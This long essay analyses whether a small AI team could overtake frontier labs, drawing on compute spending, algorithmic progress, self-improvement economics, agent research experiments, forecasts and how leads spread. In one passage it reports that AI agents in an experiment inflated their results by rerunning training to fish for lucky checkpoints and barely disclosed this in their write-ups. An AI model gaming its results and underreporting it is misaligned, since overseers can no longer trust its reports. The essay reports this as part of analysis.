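The compute used to run a model for customers is the easiest to fund because customers pay for it. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) cites the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, which lists $11.6 billion in revenue and $5.6 billion in compute spending for the second quarter of 2026. A team that kept its model secret wouldn't need compute to serve customers, but it wouldn't have revenue from them either.

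Anthropic's compute spending rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). Tully reports that the company also has contracts for $630 billion of capacity and must pay for 70% of that whether it uses it or not. A team that suddenly needed a very large cluster would find that its biggest rivals had already reserved a great many chips.

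Suppose a small team spends $100 million a year on research compute. Anthropic's latest rate of compute spending is about $40 billion a year. If 60% of that goes to research, as it did in 2025, Anthropic spends 240 times as much as the team. To match Anthropic's effective compute, the team would need methods 240 times as efficient as Anthropic's.

### Ideas whose value depends on scale

Gains of that size have happened, but over many years. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms cut the compute a language model needs for a given result by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the individual improvements that add up to this gain.

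Researchers started with small transformers and removed one improvement at a time, such as a better optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes to the network's numbers. Most of the improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. They also compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the older kind of network it replaced. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient, but the measured figure was 7.9, so the improvements overlap.

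Next they checked whether any of the gains grew with compute. They trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and plotted error against compute. As compute rose, early and modern transformers improved at almost the same rate. The LSTM improved more slowly, so it fell further behind. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a moderate level of error and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. If the trend continues up to the compute of leading models in 2023, switching from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

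One other gain grows with scale. From 2020, a widely read analysis encouraged developers to build models that were too large for the amount of text they trained on, and a 2022 paper corrected the balance. At 2023 scale, Gundlach and colleagues put that correction at 3.7 and all the remaining improvements at 2.6:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

Their own unrounded total is 3,360. The two gains that grow with scale account for 88% of it, measured in doublings. For a training run of only 10¹⁶ operations, the whole gain since 2012 may be about 20-fold, less than the improvement in chips over a similar period.

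The factor of 352 lies far outside the range of the experiments, and a small error in the slope of the LSTM's curve would change it a lot. Developers spent years learning how to tune large transformers. Nobody has put the same work into large LSTMs, so they might do better than these experiments suggest. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the usual assumptions can change estimates of this kind by nearly a factor of ten.

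Gundlach's group also left out changes in training data. Patel and Han tested these directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took a typical public training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and scored them on fairly easy questions. For models trained with 10¹⁹ operations, the better text was equivalent to using 12 times as much compute, and the better recipes to using 3.7 times as much.

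This is somewhat encouraging for small teams, because good text helps even tiny models and these collections are public. But Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have room for mediocre text as well. They also think work on the network helped mainly by stopping very large runs from breaking down, which no small experiment would measure. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because both found that changes to the transformer bring only modest gains at small scale, and Patel and Han didn't test LSTMs.

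Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency at the frontier rose about 2.1-fold a year. At that pace, the 240-fold gain the small team needs would take more than seven years. One idea as good as the transformer would provide it, but only at the scale of a leading model. The team's own small experiments might show an eightfold gain from the same idea, and a large rival that copied it would gain more than the team did.

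A new method can look worse in a small test and still be better with more compute. Suppose it is half as efficient as the old one at 10¹⁸ operations, and its relative efficiency doubles each time compute rises tenfold. The two methods are level at 10¹⁹ operations, and at 10²⁵ the new one is 64 times as efficient. A team with only enough compute for the first test would drop it. An advantage can also disappear as compute grows. If a method starts out four times as efficient and its relative efficiency halves with each tenfold increase, it has no advantage left after two increases.

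*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an example of a change that looks bad in a simple test. In 2019, researchers found a way to reduce the memory a transformer needs while processing text. The new version did worse than the original on passages of the same length, but it made much longer passages practical.

A small team can partly protect itself by testing each method at several sizes and comparing the slopes, as Gundlach's group did with tiny networks. These tests take little compute, but they won't reveal a method that starts to work only above some minimum size.

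### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has the same problem. The most thorough evidence comes from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare ways of training language models on mathematics problems with checkable answers. At $2 an hour, which is probably too low for the new chips used, that comes to more than $800,000.

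They found that a model's success rate, R, follows an S-shaped curve as the compute for this training, C, increases:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start and A is the ceiling that the method approaches. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A model that starts at 30% with a ceiling of 60% and a B of 2 reaches 45% at C_mid, 54% with twice that compute and 58% with four times as much. After that, more compute adds almost nothing, so the team needs a method with a higher ceiling to improve much further.

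Some training choices mainly change how quickly a model approaches its performance ceiling, while others move the ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues let the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, it improved more slowly at first but ended up better. Training on more problems at a time had the same effect. A team that stopped these comparisons early would have picked the worse option in both cases.

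One of the largest gains came from doing the last layer's arithmetic more precisely, which raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. The precision matters because the software that writes the answers and the software that adjusts the network calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. A team that missed this mismatch could easily have blamed its algorithm. Engineers who have seen such faults before are a large part of an established lab's advantage over a new one.

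The final recipe in this work combined methods that others had already published. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely predicted the next 50,000. This helps small teams, since they can recognise a poor method without paying for the full run. They still have to pay for part of it, because the fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, where the curve is less predictable, and some methods became unstable after about 4,000. The most careful comparisons took 16,000 GPU-hours each, or $32,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, and a company with $100 million could run many of them.

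A weak base model is harder to make up for. Khatri and colleagues did most of their work on a model with 8 billion parameters, and a much larger one beat its results with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, though someone had to pretrain the larger model first. Companies release some base models for anyone to use, which saves a small team that expense but gives its rivals the same starting point.

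These curves cover mathematics and some programming, with test problems similar to the training ones. They may not hold for an agent that works for days on a single task.

### What another 1% costs in labour

The amount of skilled labour needed is hard to estimate because companies don't publish how much work each improvement took. One rare public source is the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 successive records, cutting the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

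In July 2026, researchers published an estimate of the labour behind these records. Two of the most prolific contestants told them that six of their records had taken a total of about 140 hours. Those six gave a combined gain of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. The researchers also had a language model estimate the work behind every record and, after correcting for its low guesses, got about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, a further 1% costs very roughly $2,500.

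Halving the training time takes about 69 steps of 1%, or about $170,000 of labour at that rate. The cost per 1% hardly changed while the record fell from three minutes to one and a half, but the researchers doubt that it would stay flat over a wider range. The estimate also leaves out most of the work behind ideas that contestants took from published research. Changes they invented themselves needed roughly eight times as much effort per 1% as changes they copied.

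The speedrun is good news for small teams. Ten people produced 90% of the total speed-up. The two contestants who gave interviews had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Muon, an optimizer that first appeared in the contest, is now widely used. But a contestant can test an idea in minutes, while a company may have to spend millions of dollars to learn whether a pretraining method works on a leading model.

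AI agents might replace some of this labour. The same researchers propose measuring how much with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become better value than an agent. Agents tend to find the easy gains quickly and then slow down, while people keep improving the result at a steadier price. If an agent gains 1% for its first $500 and nothing after that, and a person needs $2,500 for the same 1%, the agent is better value for budgets from $500 up to $2,500, which is its expenditure horizon.

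The researchers gave six models up to $10,000 each to try to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when people repeated the measurements. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a gain of about 1.5% and a horizon of $3,300. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and had a horizon of $2,300. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about 60% of Claude Opus 4.8's gain and about 50% of GPT-5.5's, and thought the agents were mostly "fiddling with knobs".

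At the contestants' rate, a 1.5% gain takes about 21 hours of work. That is a modest saving for a budget of up to $10,000, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents because chips took 70–90% of their spending in most runs, while the human figure covers only labour. The horizons also depend heavily on the assumed price of human work. Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120 if people could gain 1% for $1,000, and $14,400 if they needed $10,000. Stronger models have come out since these tests.

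### Few people or little compute

Few people and little compute are separate handicaps, and the small teams people cite as successes seldom had both. DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero with few people, but its training run was the most expensive in AI up to that time. David Wu built KataGo without a large staff or a large cluster, but he started from methods that DeepMind and Facebook had published.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning cost only about $202,000, but that excludes pretraining and the research behind the model. Khatri and colleagues put the compute for reinforcement learning at 3.75% of the compute for pretraining. That implies about 2.7 million chip-hours for the base model, or $5.3 million at the same $2 an hour. If final runs were 10–20% of DeepSeek's research compute, roughly the share at the companies Denain and Wu examined, the work behind the model cost something like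 $28–55 million. This is a loose estimate, because DeepSeek may divide its spending differently. A start-up can still raise that much, but the resulting model was about level with one OpenAI already had.

MiniMax and Z.ai also used far less compute than the largest labs. OpenAI was on track to spend about $9 billion on research compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. MiniMax was spending at about 2% of that rate. MiniMax's models are useful commercial products, but neither company has overtaken the leading American labs. Their record supports the view that a company can follow the leaders with little compute, but doesn't show that it can get ahead of them that way.

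A few new companies are betting that a small group with the right idea can do more. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, left to start Safe Superintelligence. By November 2025, the company had raised $3 billion and revealed little else about itself. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) summarises his view that 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling and that another age of research follows it. David Silver, from DeepMind's AlphaGo team, founded Ineffable Intelligence on a similar bet.

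If Safe Superintelligence spent all of its $3 billion in one year, it could rent about 170,000 H100 chips at $2 an hour each. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million, or ten times as many. The gap in research compute would be narrower, because OpenAI also has to serve its users. But $3 billion would cover Anthropic's compute for only about four weeks at its latest rate of spending.

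A company like this has few people but, for a year or two, a fairly large amount of compute. It can run thousands of medium-sized experiments and still afford a final run on the scale of GPT-4.5's. If its idea helps mainly at larger scales, it will need more money or a partner to get the full benefit, while several of its rivals could use the idea at that scale straight away. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 at between 1 million and 2.5 million H100s' worth, about as much as OpenAI's, and says OpenAI had committed to spending some $50 billion on compute in 2026. The company's lead over labs of that size would last only until they learned the method.

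## Whether AI that does AI research would let one lab pull away

AlphaGo Zero got better at Go but not at designing Go programs, so people had to make every change to the design of its network, search or learning rule. An AI that does AI research could make such changes in its successor. The training loop would produce a better AI researcher, which would then improve the training loop. This is the software feedback loop, which assumes a fixed stock of chips.

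AI has already contributed to AI research on a small scale. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system built on a language model, which found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%. They also quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that with AI that helps make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". A 1% saving won't do that, but larger savings might, depending on how quickly new ideas get harder to find and how many chips it takes to test them.

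### How the loop speeds up or dies out

Let S be the level of a lab's software, meaning its algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In its usual form, it gives the growth rate of S as

growth rate = a × L^λ × S^(−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and a is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers makes software improve twice as fast. Economists usually expect λ to be less than 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same team's percentage rate of software improvement halves each time S doubles.

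With human researchers, L grows only as fast as the lab can hire. With AI researchers, better software lets the same chips do more research, so suppose that L rises in step with S. Putting S in place of L gives

growth rate = a × S^(λ − β)

Growth now speeds up as software improves if λ/β is greater than 1. If the ratio is below 1, growth slows down even though AI does all the research.

With λ at 1.2 and β at 1, every doubling of S raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15. The next doubling therefore takes about 87% as long as the last. With λ at 0.8, it takes 15% longer. If the first doubling takes six months, these small differences soon add up:

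| λ | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 87% | 35 months |
| 1.0 | 1 | 100% | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 1 | 115% | 121 months |

Ten doublings improve software about a thousandfold. In the top row, the doublings shorten so fast that infinitely many would fit into 46 months. Real algorithms must have some limit, so the equation has to fail before then.

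Growth speeds up if λ/β is above 1, and the difference λ − β determines how sharply. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the ratio is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 93% as long as the last.

Past growth rates give an estimate of λ/β without separate measurements of λ and β. If software has improved at a steady rate while labs expanded, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty. So λ/β equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold yearly rise for both, which puts the ratio at 1, on the border.

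Others lean towards a higher figure. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, conclude that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. Whitfill and Wu cite earlier work that found this possible but had mixed evidence from different kinds of software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also expects the loop to continue despite diminishing returns, but warns that the data are limited and the models simplified. An estimate of "about 1" leaves the outcome uncertain, because ratios of 0.8 and 1.2 lead to very different futures.

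### When research runs short of chips

The equation counts only labour, but researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Let K be research compute, and replace L with a research input, R, that depends on both:

R = 2 / (1/K + 1/L)

If K stays at 1 and L starts at 1, R starts at 1. Doubling the labour raises R to 1.33, multiplying it by ten raises R to 1.82, and multiplying it by a thousand raises R to just under 2. Unlimited labour can therefore at most double the research input. Because ideas keep getting harder to find, the growth rate would fall again after a burst of faster progress, even with λ at 1.2 and β at 1.

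Labour may be a better substitute for chips than this formula assumes, because a clever researcher can sometimes design a small experiment that answers the same question as a large one. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a lab that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. In the formula above, σ is one half. A fixed stock of chips puts a ceiling on research input when σ is below 1, but not when it is above 1.

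Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek's spending on compute and staff between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to staff over that period, and the labs used far more of it per employee. They estimated σ at 2.58, and at that value AI labour could make up for a shortage of chips.

They then repeated the estimate, measuring compute by the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing got cheaper. This gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

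Both results rest on 27 yearly observations and some rough assumptions. Whitfill and Wu counted all employees because their data didn't separate researchers from other staff. They also assumed that every lab always used one third as much compute for research as for training. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which suggests that one third is much too low. This error wouldn't affect σ if the true fraction stayed constant. If it changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, the second one badly.

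Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a lab could test this directly by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. An easier method would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Much depends on how large experiments have to be. If small experiments of a fixed size are informative enough, better software loosens the compute limit by letting the same chips run more of them. If experiments have to keep pace with the largest models, better software doesn't loosen the limit, because it raises the effective compute of the experiments and the models by the same factor. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* concludes that a loop running on software alone probably couldn't take off in the second case, and that nobody knows which case is right. The second may be right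 because the value of some methods, such as the transformer, depends on scale.

People can also be the bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways better technology helps AI do research. It gets more research out of each chip, and it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If AI does 90% of a project instantly and people take as long as ever over the rest, the project takes a tenth as long as before, and running a hundred times as many AIs won't shorten it further. An AI able to take over half of the remaining human work would halve the remaining time. According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, a British government guide from November 2026, people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

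### Training time and Davidson's estimate

A new algorithm often brings no benefit until the lab has trained a model with it, and Eth and Davidson note that training a system from scratch takes months. If a three-month training run follows each of the ten doublings in the top row of the table, and research and training don't overlap, the total rises from 35 months to 65. By the tenth doubling, the research takes less than two months, which is shorter than the training run.

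A lab can shorten the training delay by using some of its software gains to train models faster. If software becomes four times as efficient between one model and the next, the same chips can train a model with twice the effective compute in half the time. Some improvements, such as better tools or further training of an existing model, don't need a new base model. Eth and Davidson think workarounds could allow a runaway loop despite the training delay and the compute that experiments require.

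Davidson's estimate from 2023 had a wider scope, because it let spending on chips grow and let AI take over human work bit by bit. It put the distance between AI that can do a fifth of human work and AI that can do all of it at about 3.5 orders of magnitude of effective compute, or roughly a 3,000-fold increase. Effective compute would grow by about 1.3 orders of magnitude a year, or 20-fold:

3.5 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 2.7 years

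Davidson's forecast of about three years is now mostly of historical interest, because he had to guess how AI would affect research before any lab could measure it.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to calculate whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale. Judging by past models, each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points. If λ/β is 1, the loop speeds up by itself only if those 4.5 points are enough to double the lab's research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet this threshold, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

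The observed gain seems smaller. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nobody had clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported working about four times as fast with Claude. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency multiplies research effort by about 1.5, so the loop would fade without more chips or people. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising.

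The 15% threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving, and they list very different estimates of that. Keeping their other numbers the same, the threshold changes as follows:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | λ/β | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (their choice) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

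If the highest estimate is right, a gain of 9% per point is already enough. But that estimate is more recent than the others, and research effort may have grown faster than threefold a year over the same period. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would lower λ/β and raise the threshold again, so we can't tell from this calculation whether the labs are above or below it.

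Crossing the line might also bring only a temporary spurt. If half of the compute in a training run goes into a process that AI can optimise and half into one that it can't, eliminating the compute needed for the first would double overall efficiency, and then the gains would stop. Cunningham and colleagues think spurts of this kind are very likely, because AI will be better at some parts of model training than at others. They also consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI might get rapidly better at tasks that a program can check, including optimising its own code, without improving similarly at most other work.

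### What AI researchers can do alone

Two experiments in 2026 gave AI agents a research problem to solve on their own. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's experiment, which tested whether an agent could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that it had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

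On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. It achieved 15% when compared at equal training time and without the score improvements that Owen and Bye ruled out. Fable 5's method achieved 2%, according to Epoch AI's full report, and Owen and Bye treat it as a failure.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs and benefiting from lucky ones. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and its final write-up mentioned them only in passing. So a person would have to check everything the agents reported, which cancels some of the labour they save. Two newer models didn't fully match the human paper's results although they had probably seen the paper in training, so carrying out a known idea was difficult too.

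One method is a small sample. The comparison also puts the agents at a disadvantage, because Epoch AI chose a human idea that had worked well enough to become a paper, and most ideas that human researchers try don't.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested more of the research process in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and further credit for chips. The original authors graded the agent-written papers as if for a leading conference and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

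The agents did all the engineering without help. They proposed directions close to those the human authors had taken, but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the papers, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on in the same direction. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same ways. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but Kirgis and colleagues thought the papers were too poor for that to explain the result.

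In both experiments, the agents were much better at running experiments than at judging the value of the results. That fits with which skills are easiest to train in a loop, because a program can check whether code runs but not whether a research direction is promising. The gap may be narrowing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of AI and human decisions about what to do next in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

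According to official assessments from the summer, AI research still needs people. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, didn't believe that GPT-5.6 Sol would make fully automated AI research possible. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places the whole GPT-5.6 family below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

### How much faster the labs are moving

A lab can speed up long before its AI can work alone. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* used interviews and internal data to estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

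This is based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, reports that the pace increased 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The estimate also applies to well-specified tasks, so it can't rule out the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

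Outsiders can't check more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said that this evidence could help other developers speed up. METR adds that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation.

If the estimate is right, AI must be making Anthropic's researchers much more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A lab's models improve through better software and more training compute. If each used to contribute half of the growth, and compute keeps growing at its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast as before to double the total, because (1 + 3)/2 = 2.

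Software research needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, research input is the square root of the product of labour and experimental compute, so tripling it with the same chips takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for software progress two to three times as fast, which requires four to nine times the labour. The final estimate is about ten times the labour, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from the company's internal models.

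In the example with K fixed at 1, no amount of labour could triple research input. If METR is right about the size of the acceleration and its cause, compute limits Anthropic's research less than that formula implies. This evidence is indirect, though, and METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration are redacted.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in October 2026. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and the lab credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that, according to the model's published documentation, DeepMind's warning levels for automated and accelerated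 AI research had not been reached. In late November, however, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

The two statements from DeepMind can both be true. A steadily rising index reflects the total pace of progress, which might have fallen without AI's help as ideas got harder to find. The October report is still better evidence about acceleration than a remark in an interview. The contrast with Anthropic may be real, or it may come from the two labs using different internal indexes.

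### Forecasts of automated research

METR's estimate quickly changed some forecasts. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had made only small changes to its dates in August, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved them sharply forward. Their main milestone is the "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The table compares their forecasts with a survey and a forecast by Jack Clark, both of which Cunningham and colleagues cite, and with one that the researcher Ege Erdil gave in a debate published by Dwarkesh Patel:

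| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | August 2025 | Growth rate of effective compute triples by 2029 | 20% |
| Superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) | August 2025 | The same | 8% |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic | May 2026 | AI can build its own successor without people by the end of 2028 | 60% |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
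| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | An intelligence explosion yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 | About 20% |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The dates 2027 and 2040 are for different events, so they can't be compared directly. The most comparable forecasts are of AI that beats the best human experts. Lifland and colleagues think this is at least 35% likely before 2028, while Erdil puts it at about 20% with a deadline one year later.

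Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Simple extrapolations, including trends in research judgement and in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles, gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the simulations in which AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast, which was their reading of METR's report. When they also required that AI had made progress only 1.2 times as fast in May, the forecast moved later, because this implied slower growth than in most of those simulations.

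The forecast is therefore only partly independent of METR's estimate, which the forecasters name as their biggest single source of evidence. If the estimate turns out to be 1.3, much of the forecast's change since August loses its basis. The forecasters also published in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors. Their record gives some reason for caution too. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Their August 2026 forecast was too slow, with their most aggressive model giving less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they now infer for November.

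### AI researchers run on chips

Automated research would remove one disadvantage of a small team, its lack of staff, because the team could run as many AI researchers as its chips allow. But larger rivals with far more chips could run more AI researchers, so their advantage in hardware would also become an advantage in labour.

The software equation shows how large that advantage could be. Let C be the number of chips a lab has for running AI researchers, so that research labour is C × S. The growth rate becomes

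growth rate = a × C^λ × S^(λ − β)

If λ is 1.2 and β is 1, values that favour rapid acceleration, a rival with ten times as many chips and equally good software improves 10^1.2 times as fast, or about 16 times. To match that pace, the small team would need software a million times better than its rival's, because 1,000,000^0.2 equals 10^1.2. If λ/β is below 1, better software slows further progress, so no software advantage would be enough. A limit on experiments doesn't help the small team either, because its rival also has more chips to run them.

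If two labs instead have equal numbers of chips, then with the same exponents, the one whose software is twice as good improves about 15% faster, so its advantage grows even if neither lab makes any further mistakes or lucky discoveries. With λ at 0.8, it improves about 13% more slowly, and the gap shrinks. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a rapid acceleration could turn relatively small differences in technical skill between AI providers into large differences in power. Their model also allows for a slower loop in which better AI earns a company more revenue, which buys more chips.

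These calculations assume that the rival also has AI that can do research. A small team could still get far ahead if its AI could do research alone while everyone else's needed people at every step, and if it kept that advantage long enough to improve its AI greatly or obtain many more chips. Byrnes's missing algorithm might give a team such an advantage. The strongest evidence of acceleration so far comes from a large company, Anthropic, which already spends about $40 billion a year on compute.

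## How quickly rivals catch up with the leading models

If AI has made Anthropic's research about twice as fast, that advantage lasts until other labs get as much help from their own AI. Nobody knows how long that will take, but the history of language models shows how long earlier advantages lasted. That history is in one way better evidence than Go, because several rich companies competed throughout and kept many of their methods private.

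### How a gain gets out

The simplest way for a gain to spread is for the lab to publish it. DeepMind's paper led to the copies of AlphaGo Zero, and DeepSeek released R1's method together with the trained model. Publication can also help stronger labs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that large labs read what small ones publish, so a small team that describes a good idea gives it to rivals with more chips. A lab can prevent this kind of spread by publishing nothing.

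Staff are harder to control, because researchers take what they know to their next employer. Some have moved from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, for example. Researchers also move to the largest labs, which can pay more. A junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. High pay slows the loss of staff, and a lab can also limit the damage by telling each researcher only part of a method. It is hard to say by how many months staff moves shorten a lead, since rivals are usually learning in other ways at the same time.

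Secrecy can't prevent independent discovery. Anthony and colleagues found AlphaGo Zero's training loop on their own. Similarly, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2024, a few months before OpenAI released o1-preview, the first version of o1, every major lab was publishing research on letting models calculate for longer before they answer. An idea is safe from independent discovery only if nobody else is looking for it, which is why the view that a small team could get far ahead relies on a missing algorithm in a neglected area.

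Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough for rivals to reproduce it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after one had done it. A small group of academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had made only limited information public. A lab can prevent this by keeping its result secret, but then it can't sell the product.

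Theft could end a lead almost overnight. A model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside its network, are stored as computer data, and 750 billion weights at one byte each take up 750 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The thief would still need chips to run the model and people able to improve it. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI hardware and software while secretly working with Chinese companies. It is hard to judge from known cases how common theft is, because the most successful thefts are the least likely to become public. Labs can make theft harder by giving very few people access to the weights and watching for large transfers.

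### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation requires no inside knowledge. A company sends a rival's model a great many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude.

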